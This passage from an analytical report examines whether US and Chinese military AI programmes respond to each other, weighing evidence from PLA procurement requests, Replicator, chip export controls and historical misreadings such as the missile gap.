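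The undersea requests closely match an American strength. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and the PLA asked for software to recognize them from sonar data and to improve torpedo homing. It also wanted models of the ocean's background noise, salinity and temperature, which affect how well sonar works. In space, it sought algorithms to determine satellites' orbits, detect unusual satellite behavior, and interfere with satellite communications.

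Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The "emphasis" on countering American advantages is therefore their judgement from reading the documents. Other researchers can't easily check it, since the requests are no longer online and the report doesn't cite individual ones. Some classifications are also uncertain. In the space requests, an "algorithm" might involve AI or only orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor detects.

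Most of the requests seem to have been for small, quick experiments, and none was for a major weapon system. The PLA's most important projects are presumably classified, so the requests can't show how much it cares about American advantages.

The PLA's motives are also unclear from the requests. When the PLA requests sonar software to detect something, the analysts infer which country it is targeting. The United States is the obvious candidate, but there are others, because China also has territorial claims in the East and South China Seas. One request for testing encryption probably refers to MISTY1, a standard that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013.

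### Offsetting, copying and leapfrogging

A military that wants to overcome a rival's advantage can offset it, copy it or leapfrog it. Copying means acquiring the same capability for the same purpose. Leapfrogging means skipping a stage the rival went through to try to reach the next stage first.

The PLA's interest in drone swarms is the clearest example of an offset. Kania described an exhibit in China's Military Museum in which swarms scout, jam and attack an aircraft carrier. If cheap drones can overwhelm a carrier's defences, China doesn't need to match the American carrier fleet. China Electronics Technology Group flew swarms of 67, 119 and then, in May 2018, 200 fixed-wing drones. Kania cautioned, though, that a swarm's size reveals little about how autonomous it is. The later request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once shows that the interest has lasted.

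The PLA's interest in cognitive electronic warfare, which uses machine learning to adapt jamming and other countermeasures during a fight, is closer to copying. Kania attributed that interest partly to concern about American work on the same problem.

Carrier aviation may be a case of leapfrogging. When China unveiled the CH-7 stealth drone in 2018, observers speculated that its navy might become the first to operate uncrewed combat aircraft from carriers.

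Kania suggested that inexperience with crewed carrier aircraft could give China's navy a reason to move faster. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, called intelligentization a "rare strategic opportunity" for leapfrogging.

Offsets are the best evidence of American influence, because their design depends on what they are meant to defeat. China would have much less reason to build anti-carrier swarms if there were no American carriers to attack. Copying is weaker evidence, because it could be a reaction to a threat or simple imitation of the leading military. Leapfrogging depends less on the rival's latest programme, because the follower is exploiting its own late start.

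But even the swarms have a partly domestic explanation. Kania (2020) found in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the weapons China described as autonomous or intelligentized built on its existing strengths in uncrewed systems and missiles. The PLA may have chosen swarms to threaten carriers partly because Chinese industry already knew how to build them.

### Motives inside China

The 863 Plan, a state technology programme, supported early Chinese research on AI from the late 1980s, long before the Third Offset, so the Third Offset can't be the origin of Chinese interest. The United States could still have influenced that early research. Kania noted that the United States and Japan had large computing programmes at about the same time, and Qian was already pointing to American progress in 1988.

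The PLA buys decision-support software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. This motive seems to have little to do with American AI, but it does depend partly on the United States. The PLA has to prepare its commanders for a possible war against a much more experienced military, and their shortcomings would matter less if the likely opponent were weaker.

The PLA's requests for internal security tools are a clearer exception, because American military advantage does not explain them. China has spent more on internal security than on defence over the past several years, according to Probasco and colleagues. The PLA requests in their collection include a security system with more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones, tools to search phones for signs of gambling, and portable equipment for making deepfakes in Tibet.

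Xi's plans for technology also reach well beyond the rivalry. An April 2017 article in The Strategy Bridge described how successive national science plans had committed China to long-term investment in strategic technologies, including AI. According to a Chinese state media report that Kania cites, Xi called for military innovation in August 2014, three months before Hagel announced his initiative. The call therefore can't have been a response to that initiative. Xi presented the call as a response to worldwide military trends, though the United States led many of them.

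### Applying the four tests

The answers to the tests of timing, fit, statements and what China would have done anyway vary from one Chinese effort to another.

| Chinese effort | Timing | Fit with an American advantage | Statements | Likely without American pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI development plan | After the Third Offset and AlphaGo, but with roots in 2015 | Weak; most goals are civilian | Two advisers pointed to the Go defeats | Yes, in some form |
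| Submarine detection and counter-space tools | Inconclusive; the American lead is much older | Strong | None that explain the requests | Partly, for use against other countries |
| Decision-support software | After AlphaGo, but Chinese interest dates from 1988 | Moderate | Joint Staff Department pointed to AlphaGo | Probably |
| Internal security tools | No American step to respond to | None | None about the United States | Yes |

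The timing of the PLA's submarine-detection projects is little help in judging whether American advantage drove them, because that advantage is longstanding. American submarines were hard to find long before anyone could train a neural network on sonar recordings. Most plausibly, the PLA began these projects when it did because AI advanced in the 2010s, and it chose their targets because of American strengths.

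Events in 2017 offer a rough test of what the PLA would have done without the Third Offset. The Strategy Bridge noted that by April the initiative's future was uncertain, because the new defence secretary, James Mattis, intended to evaluate it. Beijing still released its AI plan in July, and Xi called for faster intelligentization in October. If the Third Offset had been the main cause of China's push, Beijing might reasonably have hesitated. The test is imperfect, since large bureaucracies change course slowly and the Pentagon continued much of the work under other names. But many other countries, including American allies, were also pursuing military AI, so it is hard to believe that the PLA would not have done the same.

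Chinese strategists believed that they were behind, and they traced the gap to American companies as well as US military programmes. The evidence doesn't show that the Pentagon's plans mattered more. The claim that the PLA chose projects to close or offset the gap is plausible for submarine detection, counter-space tools and anti-carrier swarms, mainly because these are so well suited to countering American strengths. Private records of PLA decisions could make that case much stronger, but none are known. The claim fails for internal security, and American advantage is at most one of several motives for decision-support software.

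The sequence began even before the Third Offset. Wood traced China's modernization goals to the precision warfare American forces demonstrated in the 1991 Gulf War. According to The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019), Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary and one of the Third Offset's main architects, later joined Greg Grant in describing the initiative as a way to disrupt an offset strategy China was already pursuing. On that account, the American initiative that worried Chinese strategists was a reaction to what China had built since the Gulf War.

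## Does fear of China drive American military AI?

American officials began the Third Offset because they thought China and Russia might soon be able to keep American forces out of a war near their borders. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, listed three problems in Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017). Most American combat power sits in the United States, so an opponent fighting close to home would start with more forces nearby. China and Russia had nearly matched America's ability to link sensors, command posts and guided weapons across a whole theatre, and could fire those weapons as far as America could. They had also spent heavily on cyber operations, jamming and anti-satellite weapons that could disable American networks. Strategists call this combination anti-access/area denial because it makes a region hard to enter and dangerous to move through.

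Chinese AI is not on this list. The Third Offset was a reaction to missiles and sensors, and the Pentagon turned to AI as the remedy after the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises it, recommended adding AI and autonomous systems to American battle networks. Work also told Eliason that commercial companies, not government laboratories, were driving the technology. That helps explain why the Pentagon chose AI in the mid-2010s instead of putting the effort into more missiles or better-protected air bases.

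Hagel warned in a memo to Pentagon officials, quoted by the Foreign Policy Association, that American dominance in key areas of warfare was "eroding". But he had other motives too. When he announced the initiative in November 2014, he cited uncertain budgets and the Pentagon's need for private expertise as well as China and Russia, according to Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014). Expecting tight budgets gives a military a reason to want cheaper machines whoever the enemy is.

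### Who acted first?

The answer depends on the year the account starts. Work said in 2015 that the American lead in guided weapons was shrinking (Cronk, 2015, *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*). An article in Small Wars Journal (2025), like Wood, starts with the 1991 Gulf War. The United States had developed its precision weapons to fight Soviet tank armies. China then built its own missiles and sensors, the United States responded with the Third Offset, and this in turn intensified China's push for new military technology, according to Kania's Hoover Institution essay.

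This sequence comes closest to a full action-reaction process in the rivalry, because there is evidence that each side responded to the other. It also undermines any claim that one government has only been responding. An American official who starts with Chinese missiles in the 2000s will see China as the challenger, while a PLA officer who starts in 1991 will see the United States that way. The United States had the weapons first, but it hadn't built them to fight China.

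One objection is that China would have built the missiles anyway, because it wanted to be able to take Taiwan and expected American forces to interfere. If so, the Gulf War influenced which weapons the PLA built more than its decision to build them.

### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator Initiative, which aimed to field several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning machines cheap enough to lose in battle, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks said they would help to overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass: more ships, more missiles, more people", as quoted by Amber Wang in the South China Morning Post. In a second speech nine days later, Hicks said that China had spent 20 years building a military "carefully crafted to blunt the operational advantages we've enjoyed for decades", according to the Department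 of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). A House Armed Services Committee hearing that autumn also opened with China's "sheer mass".

The planning was a less direct response to China than the speeches suggested. *Move Fast and Scale*, a 2026 account by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, describes the PLA's advance as the source of the urgency. But it also recounts how Joy Shanaberger, an adviser to Hicks, proposed in June 2023 that the Pentagon's leaders pick one ambitious project and use it to overcome the department's slow procurement. The team called the idea the "Trojan Horse" and later "The Thing". Hicks chose uncrewed systems as its subject only after that, partly because the services had long neglected them. The Navy, for example, had turned a planned carrier strike drone into a refuelling tanker.

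The choice did suit a war with China. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight that war, had put such drones first among the technologies it wanted the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to accelerate. China was therefore the reason for the urgency and for much of the intended use, while the initiative took its form from frustration with procurement. It's hard to see why Hicks and Sherman would invent a story in which the drones came second, even though they would naturally like to be remembered as reformers.

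Replicator was also small, costing about $1 billion over two years, less than a tenth of one percent of the Pentagon's budget for the period. By June 2025 the military had received hundreds of systems and had thousands more on contract, according to a former official whom Hicks and Sherman cite. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work later that year.

A follow-up, Replicator 2, had little to do with China. In 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin decided that it would focus on defences against small drones. Hicks and Sherman attribute his decision to drone threats against American forces in the Middle East, Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea, Russia's use of Iranian drones in Ukraine, and sightings of drones over bases in the United States.

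Beijing noticed the first Replicator. Within days of the launch, Chinese state television broadcast a segment on the plan "against China", with a hologram of Hicks beside the presenter, and it marked the first anniversary with a half-hour special. Hicks and Sherman concluded that they had unsettled Beijing. But television coverage is poor evidence of how the PLA responded, and some Chinese commentators dismissed the plan as "a fantasy". The PLA had also been interested in swarms for several years before Replicator began.

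### The January 2026 directive

Hegseth's order to create an "AI-first" force is weaker evidence of fear of China than it first appears, because the unclassified text of the memorandum never names China. The Department of War does use the phrase "AI arms race" in it and calls for building on the American lead over "our adversaries". A classified annex may name China.

Hegseth did not name China either when he launched the strategy at SpaceX's base in Texas. He said the Pentagon had been running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race", according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He may have left China out for diplomatic reasons. In a speech the month before, he called China's military build-up "rapid, formidable and holistic", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in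 Defense Plan*. In the same speech he said the administration wanted "a stable peace, fair trade and respectful relations" with Beijing, according to an article posted by the 168th Wing, an Air National Guard unit.

*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) treats the strategy as a contest with China over how fast each military can spread new technology through its forces. This is a reasonable interpretation, but Hegseth wrote in the memorandum itself that the race was "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, which is almost a definition of technological momentum. The obstacles he wanted to remove were also American: offices that hoard data, slow security approvals and cumbersome contracts. The Pentagon would have listed much the same obstacles if it had compared itself only with Google.

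Some evidence suggests that American officials draw the comparison with China in private as well as in speeches. Senator Elissa Slotkin told a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in May that senators had recently received a classified briefing on the AI race, "particularly vis-à-vis China". The briefing's contents are secret, so her remark doesn't show whether anything China did changed an American programme.

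### The September 2025 parade

On September 3, 2025, China paraded several models of drones that could fly autonomously alongside crewed fighters. Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was lagging, according to three American defence and intelligence officials cited in *US, China race to build AI weapons as autonomous arms competition* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, New York Times, April 2026). The government then pressed companies to do more. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence company, began making similar-looking drones at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap with China.

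The American drone effort began years before the parade that is said to have prompted it. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental American drone of this type, first flew in March 2019. By March 2023 the Air Force was planning around a notional fleet of 1,000 such aircraft under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and a competitor, General Atomics, to build and test the first ones. Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade.

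The parade therefore can't have caused the programme, but it might have sped it up. Production started six months after the parade, which is enough time to hire workers sooner or bring forward deliveries of parts. But Anduril had its own reason to hurry, since it was competing with General Atomics for orders and a working production line would help it win them. A contract change or a Pentagon order from the autumn of 2025 would be much stronger evidence that the parade had an effect than one anonymous official's explanation.

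On the available evidence, the parade helped to justify a programme that already existed and may have brought production forward by up to three months. The officials' account appeared while the administration was seeking a $1.5 trillion defence budget, and a rival's new aircraft are a stronger argument for funding than a schedule drawn up two years earlier. This conclusion does not depend on whether the officials were right that American drones were behind.

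American drones may also have influenced Chinese ones. In February 2024, Stokes compared China's FH-97A, a drone of this type, to the American "loyal wingman" concept. If Chinese designers built their drones because of American ones, the Pentagon was alarmed in 2025 by a version of its own idea. The resemblance alone doesn't prove this, because engineers building a cheap drone to accompany a fighter are likely to arrive at similar shapes.

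### Chip export controls

An export control is meant to reduce a rival's capability, whereas a drone programme adds to the capability of the country that builds it. In Richardson's terms, A tries to lower y directly, without adding to x. The United States began doing this broadly in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, arguing that China could use them for military purposes.

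The PLA does want these chips. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States did not allow companies to sell to China. The PLA can also benefit indirectly, by using Chinese models trained on American-designed chips. One unit requested a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

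Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA doesn't need American chips and can't rely on them because of security risks. The PLA's requests for American chips are evidence against this, and Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips. But the requests don't show that the PLA received any, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell how widely the PLA uses American chips.

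Washington has not consistently tried to deny China advanced chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration began allowing companies to seek licences to sell China the H200, another powerful Nvidia chip. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called the export policy "incoherent", according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. The licences would be difficult to explain if fear of Chinese military AI dominated American policy. Supporters of the sales reply that Chinese companies will remain dependent on American technology if they can buy it. That is a strategic argument, but it also serves Nvidia's commercial interests.

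China has responded mainly by trying to become self-reliant. Many of the PLA procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. Beijing has issued guidance intended to limit the use of foreign chips in Chinese AI laboratories. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run their models on more domestic chips, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips.

China's policy of favoring domestic chips predates the controls, as its State Council had already listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in 2017. But the controls gave Chinese companies a new reason to follow the policy, because a company that has lost a supplier once might well worry about losing it again. Relaxing the controls would not remove that worry, so China's continued preference for domestic chips after December 2025 is not strong evidence that the controls had no effect.

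Denial can thus lead a rival to build what it would otherwise have bought, but building takes time, which the policy is supposed to gain. Hindustan Times reported that American experts estimate China is months behind in developing leading AI models but several years behind in producing the most advanced chips.

China also restricts some technology exports. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies to its restricted list, including speech recognition and software that recommends content to users based on their data. The Trump administration was then demanding that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, sell the app's American business, and many observers thought Beijing wanted a say in the sale.

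These restrictions resemble the American controls in form but probably deny the American military much less, because the leading American laboratories don't depend on Chinese models the way Chinese laboratories have depended on American-designed chips. Beijing may want the list mainly for bargaining, or to keep valuable technology in China.

### Wars, budgets and companies

The war in Ukraine influenced Replicator from the beginning. In the same September 2023 speech in which she invoked China's 20-year build-up, Hicks described flocks of drones "building on what we've seen in Ukraine". The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* (2024) reports that she later called the war "a window into how future wars will be waged". Replicator's first purchases included the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that can loiter before it strikes, and Hicks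 said the Pentagon was still incorporating lessons from Ukraine, according to Air University.

Ukraine and China are complementary explanations here. The war in Ukraine showed that cheap drones work, and the prospect of fighting China gave the Pentagon a reason to want thousands of them in the Pacific. The Middle East's effect has been more independent of China. The American military has sent a squadron of one-way attack drones there called LUCAS, which are modelled on Iran's Shahed.

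The services' budgets have mostly held uncrewed systems back. Money for a drone can come at the expense of a crewed aircraft or ship that a service has wanted for years, and officers who have built careers around crewed platforms have little reason to give them up. Congress slowed progress further by passing budgets late. Between 2011 and 2023, the Pentagon spent nearly five years in total under stopgap funding, which largely froze spending at existing levels. In Richardson's equations, these constraints belong in the fatigue term. The Navy gave up its strike drone while the Pentagon was warning about Chinese missiles, which shows that fear of China has limits as a cause.

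Companies have the opposite interest. Hicks announced Replicator at a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, the arms industry's largest trade group. Its president, David Norquist, welcomed the plan in an association statement as a way to "deter and outpace China". Hartung's *Will the Pentagon's Techno-Fantasies Pave the Way for War with China?* describes the occasion as a sign that the military-industrial complex was alive and taking a new turn. Hegseth's choice to speak at SpaceX invites the same suspicion. The government had announced a $739 million contract for the company days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* (2026), and he used the speech to announce that the military would adopt Grok, a model from another of Elon Musk's companies.

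Officials and executives benefit from the same story about China. At a Reagan Foundation panel on AI "for Competitive Advantage Over China", the commander of American forces in the Pacific appeared alongside the chief executive of Booz Allen, a large government contractor, according to the transcript of the foundation's *Deterrence by Design*. That doesn't show that companies are behind the policy. Hicks kept Replicator secret from most of the industry until the launch, and that December several executives complained anonymously to Politico that the programme was confusing, which suggests that they hadn't designed it.

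Companies also matter because they supply AI models that the Pentagon can't make for itself. Hegseth said the military would draw on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in AI. Where military AI relies on these models, its pace depends largely on what a few companies release and on what terms.

A dispute with one of them, Anthropic, tested how much the rivalry matters relative to other concerns. Anthropic refused to supply the military unless it was assured that its AI would not be used to surveil Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected these conditions, and in July 2026 the Air Force ordered contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control software by September 1. About a month later, contractors learned that they did not have to do so immediately, Hindustan Times reported.

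The National Security Agency, meanwhile, kept testing Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks, including those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon would hardly have tried to expel Anthropic, a leading supplier, if fear of China overrode everything else, but that fear does seem to have made the ban harder to carry out.

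### Comparing the two countries

The tests of timing, fit, statements and what would have happened anyway give mixed results for the United States, as they did for China.

| American effort | Timing | Fit with a Chinese strength | Statements | Likely without China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset | After China's missile build-up | Strong, but Russia had similar strengths | Work and Hagel pointed to China and Russia | Partly, because of Russia |
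| Replicator | After the build-up and the start of the Ukraine war | Strong | Hicks named China in public and in a later account | Probably smaller and later |
| Replicator 2 | After drone attacks in the Middle East and Ukraine | Weak | Mostly about other threats | Yes |
| January 2026 directive | No particular Chinese step came before it | Weak; mostly about internal obstacles | "Adversaries", with no mention of China | Probably, in some form |
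| Drones to accompany fighters | Programme predates the parade; early production followed it | Strong | One official tied the early start to China | Early start uncertain |
| Chip export controls | After China's 2017 push for AI | Aimed at a Chinese weakness | Officials pointed to Chinese military use | No |

American statements are stronger evidence of a reaction to China than Chinese statements are of a reaction to the United States. Hicks named China as the reason for Replicator and later published an account of the internal discussions, whereas no PLA official is known to have done anything similar for a Chinese programme. Part of this difference is due to openness, since American officials have to persuade Congress in public and former ones write memoirs. The PLA could be reacting just as strongly to the United States but leaving much less evidence of it.

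Chinese strategists wrote mainly about catching up, while Hegseth writes about extending a lead. The officials who judged after the parade that American drones were lagging did not share his confidence. Fear of losing a lead can drive a programme as well as fear of being behind, but it is harder to relieve, because the leading side can always imagine a rival about to overtake it.

The American and Chinese military AI programmes most clearly designed with the other country in mind are mostly meant to counter its other military strengths rather than its AI. The PLA wants AI to find American submarines and overwhelm carriers, and the Pentagon wants it to offset China's missiles and numerical advantage. If China paused its AI research, it would still have those missiles, and most of the original case for the Third Offset would still hold.

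## Do the two sides misread each other's capabilities?

A government responds to the arms it believes its rival has, and it misreads the rival when that belief is wrong. Proving a misreading therefore takes evidence of both what officials or experts believed at the time and what the rival actually had. Alarmed quotations are easy to find, but they are evidence only of what people believed.

Governments can misread a rival's technology, its fielded capability or its doctrine. Suppose American analysts watch a video of 200 Chinese drones flying in formation. They misread the technology if they conclude that the drones can regroup under heavy jamming when no existing software can do that. Even if the drones can regroup, the analysts might misread fielded capability by assuming the PLA has 50 such swarms when it has one test unit. They misread doctrine if they expect the swarms to sink ships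 when the PLA plans to use them to blind radars.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The case is a useful model because both the belief and the facts are now on record. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA histories and documents, reproduces American intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecast and gives the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

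| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The agencies understood the technology fairly well, and a panel of missile specialists had correctly worked out that the Soviet SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds. But the agencies were wrong about how many missiles the Soviets would field. Soviet engineers kept testing the SS-6, and American analysts took this as a sign that Moscow would deploy it widely, but Soviet leaders had decided to field only a handful of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller successor.

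Some analysts noticed that evidence for a large missile force was missing. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated, by comparison with the American programme, that a large deployment might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of such an effort. By April 1960 a working group had evaluated about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force replied that the intelligence agencies were missing critical evidence. That was possible, since American spy planes had not covered much of the country, but by that reasoning a failure to find missiles could never count against the Air Force's estimate.

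Satellites settled the dispute. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). They also predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, which includes the actual figure of 91. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 launchers at the time and about 250 by mid-1963.

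Bird and Bird attribute the most exaggerated estimates partly to self-interest, because the Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower figures. Self-interest can't explain the whole error, though, since the CIA also guessed too high and had no missile force to pay for. Soviet deception also contributed. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized mass production of intercontinental missiles, and the CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June.

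The misreading led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once after the Soviet missile test and the Sputnik satellite launches of 1957. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

Such large overestimates were not typical of the Cold War. Of the 51 predictions by defence secretaries that Wohlstetter checked, only two had midpoints that were too high. The missile gap therefore doesn't show which way a government will err, but it does show how analysts who can't see what a rival has deployed can infer a large force from its tests and boasts. Analysts could easily make the same error about military AI, because satellites can't count algorithms.

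### Chinese estimates of American AI

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* examined 58 journal articles published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. It found that these experts tended to overestimate American military AI. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment, or of how widely American forces would use "intelligentized" weapons, and so mistook plans for existing forces. The paper compared their concerns to the missile gap, when American analysts mistook Soviet test launches for a sign of mass deployment.

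CSET measured the error against open-source reporting. This is reasonable, and probably the only option available to outsiders, but such reporting can differ from the facts. If the Pentagon had a secret programme in 2018 and a Chinese engineer correctly guessed that it existed, the engineer would appear to have overestimated American capabilities.

Public sources can also give very different figures for American spending on military AI. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, put the Pentagon's request for direct spending on AI in fiscal year 2021 at $841 million. Bloomberg Government had put American defence research on AI at $5 billion the year before. The two figures measure different things, and Dahm noted that the smaller one leaves out AI inside other weapons programmes. A Chinese author who quoted the larger figure would seem to have exaggerated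 American spending sixfold to a reader who knew only the smaller one.

The Chinese experts worried about several American systems, including the AI-enabled AGM-158C anti-ship missile, software that automatically finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and software for training and decision support. They feared that such systems could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose Chinese command networks or leave China less time to respond to an attack. These examples show more about what alarmed the experts than about what they got wrong, because they could fear a real capability without overestimating it. The evidence of error is stronger where authors cited old projections, because later public records can show that the projected forces never appeared.

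The finding is therefore good evidence that some Chinese experts overestimated what the American military had fielded, at least judging by the public record. It's weaker evidence about the Chinese leadership, which has its own intelligence services and may not rely on journal articles.

### What Chinese experts wrote about the PLA

Bresnick (2024) followed up in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reading 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrating on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. Affiliates of the PLA wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. In most of the 59 articles, the authors thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University, among China's best for engineering, wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military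 powers.

Many of the complaints were about data. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train its systems on. Other authors worried that exercises were too tame to provide a substitute. A model that learned to recognize ships in a calm exercise might fail in a battle with smoke, decoys and jamming.

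Other authors described weak sensors, including underwater ones, and communications that could not always carry drone video to analysts in real time. Weak sensors would limit the submarine-detection software the PLA has requested, because an algorithm can't recognize a submarine whose sound the sensor never picked up. Several authors also complained that the PLA lacked common technical standards and good ways to test AI weapons.

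These articles can't establish how far behind the PLA was, because most of their authors would not have known about its most secret projects, and those who did could not have written about them. Bresnick's method may also make the PLA look weaker than its experts believed it was. Bresnick focused on articles that discuss obstacles, and when an author only recommended developing a technology, counted that as a sign that the PLA needed to improve, although an officer can call for better sensors without thinking the current ones are bad.

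Censorship, however, may make the published complaints milder than the private ones, because criticizing the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career. Bresnick also thinks the authors had little reason to mislead their readers, who were mostly other Chinese defence experts.

But some of them had a reason to sound worried. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, and called for an industrial policy to fund companies working on materials for advanced sensors. CSET found that authors in the earlier sample frequently used the gap with the United States to justify faster research and more investment. These authors may well have been right about the gap, but their claims would be more convincing if they came from someone with nothing to gain or included technical details that others could check.

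### American estimates of Chinese AI

Some Americans go further than saying China is catching up. A former Pentagon software chief told the Financial Times in 2021 that the United States had already lost the AI fight to China, and Time reported in 2023 that technology leaders were warning that the country was falling behind. Bresnick cites both as examples of American concern.

The 2021 claim was wrong about the underlying technology, because in 2026 American experts still judged China to be behind in both leading AI models and advanced chips. It is harder to judge whether the claim was wrong about armed forces, because a military with slightly worse models could still be better at using them.

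Lee's 2023 study, *Overtaking on the Curve?*, reported that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones believed the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick pointed to the PLA's dependence on foreign chips and questioned whether it had enough technically skilled people, but still regarded its use of AI as a pressing concern for the United States.

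Spending figures can give a different impression from studies of performance. According to CSET's 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning*, the Chinese military (PLA) could be investing more in AI than the American military. Higher spending is compatible with the PLA's weaknesses, since a force that starts behind may have to spend more to catch up. Treating the spending as proof of what the PLA can do would be a misreading.

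Chinese publicity makes fielded capability especially hard to judge. Kania found it difficult to evaluate the sophistication of Chinese weapons described as autonomous or intelligentized, and looked for signs of progress instead. In March 2026 an official Chinese military website announced that the frigate Qinzhou was getting an algorithm to cover blind spots in its air defences, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). The website cited praise for the ship as a "major leap" in combat capability, but outsiders can't see how well the algorithm works. American officials faced the same problem with the drones in the September 2025 parade.

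American officials have also underestimated China, and the clearest recent case is its nuclear arsenal. According to a summary by Erickson (2023), the Pentagon estimated in its 2023 report on the Chinese military that China had more than 500 warheads as of May 2023, above its earlier projection, and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. By the definition used here, the earlier projection was probably a misreading, but this is not proven because the newer number is also an American estimate. Still, the Pentagon concluded that its forecasts had been too low, which is hard to explain if it always exaggerates threats to win funding.

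Slow reporting can also cause underestimates. The Pentagon's 2025 report was published in December, but Erickson (2025) observed that many of its details described the PLA only as of late 2024 or early 2025. That delay matters little for an aircraft carrier, which takes years to build. But a military can replace an AI model several times in a year, so an accurate description of PLA software could be badly out of date by the time Congress reads it.

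### Misreading how the other side would fight

American assessments of military AI often concentrate on autonomous weapons for attacking opposing forces. Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, argued that Chinese strategists are more interested in using AI to paralyse an enemy's information networks. An American planner who missed this could buy thousands of interceptors to shoot down drones and still lose the data links used to aim the interceptors.

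Translation can add to the misreading. The English version of China's 2019 defence white paper says that war is moving "towards informationized warfare". Dahm translates the Chinese version as saying that informationized warfare is evolving. The English wording suggests that China was still trying to reach a stage that the Chinese text treats as already under way.

Dahm also criticized the belief that the PLA has a rigid, Soviet-style command system that would leave its units helpless if an enemy cut them off from headquarters. PLA theorists think they can reduce this danger by building decisions into plans and systems before a war starts. Bresnick was less sure, and warned that centralized decision-making might keep the PLA from making good use of decision-support software. The two positions are compatible, because Dahm describes what the PLA believes it can do, and a plan written in advance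 may fail when the enemy does something unexpected.

Chinese analysts have misread American plans too. Some called the Third Offset a hoax, for example, although documented work followed its launch.

### Does the PLA overrate AI itself?

A military can also misread the technology itself. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, examined about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization. Forty of the 132 described uses in military decision-making, the most common of the four main applications in the sample, and 27 described uncrewed weapons.

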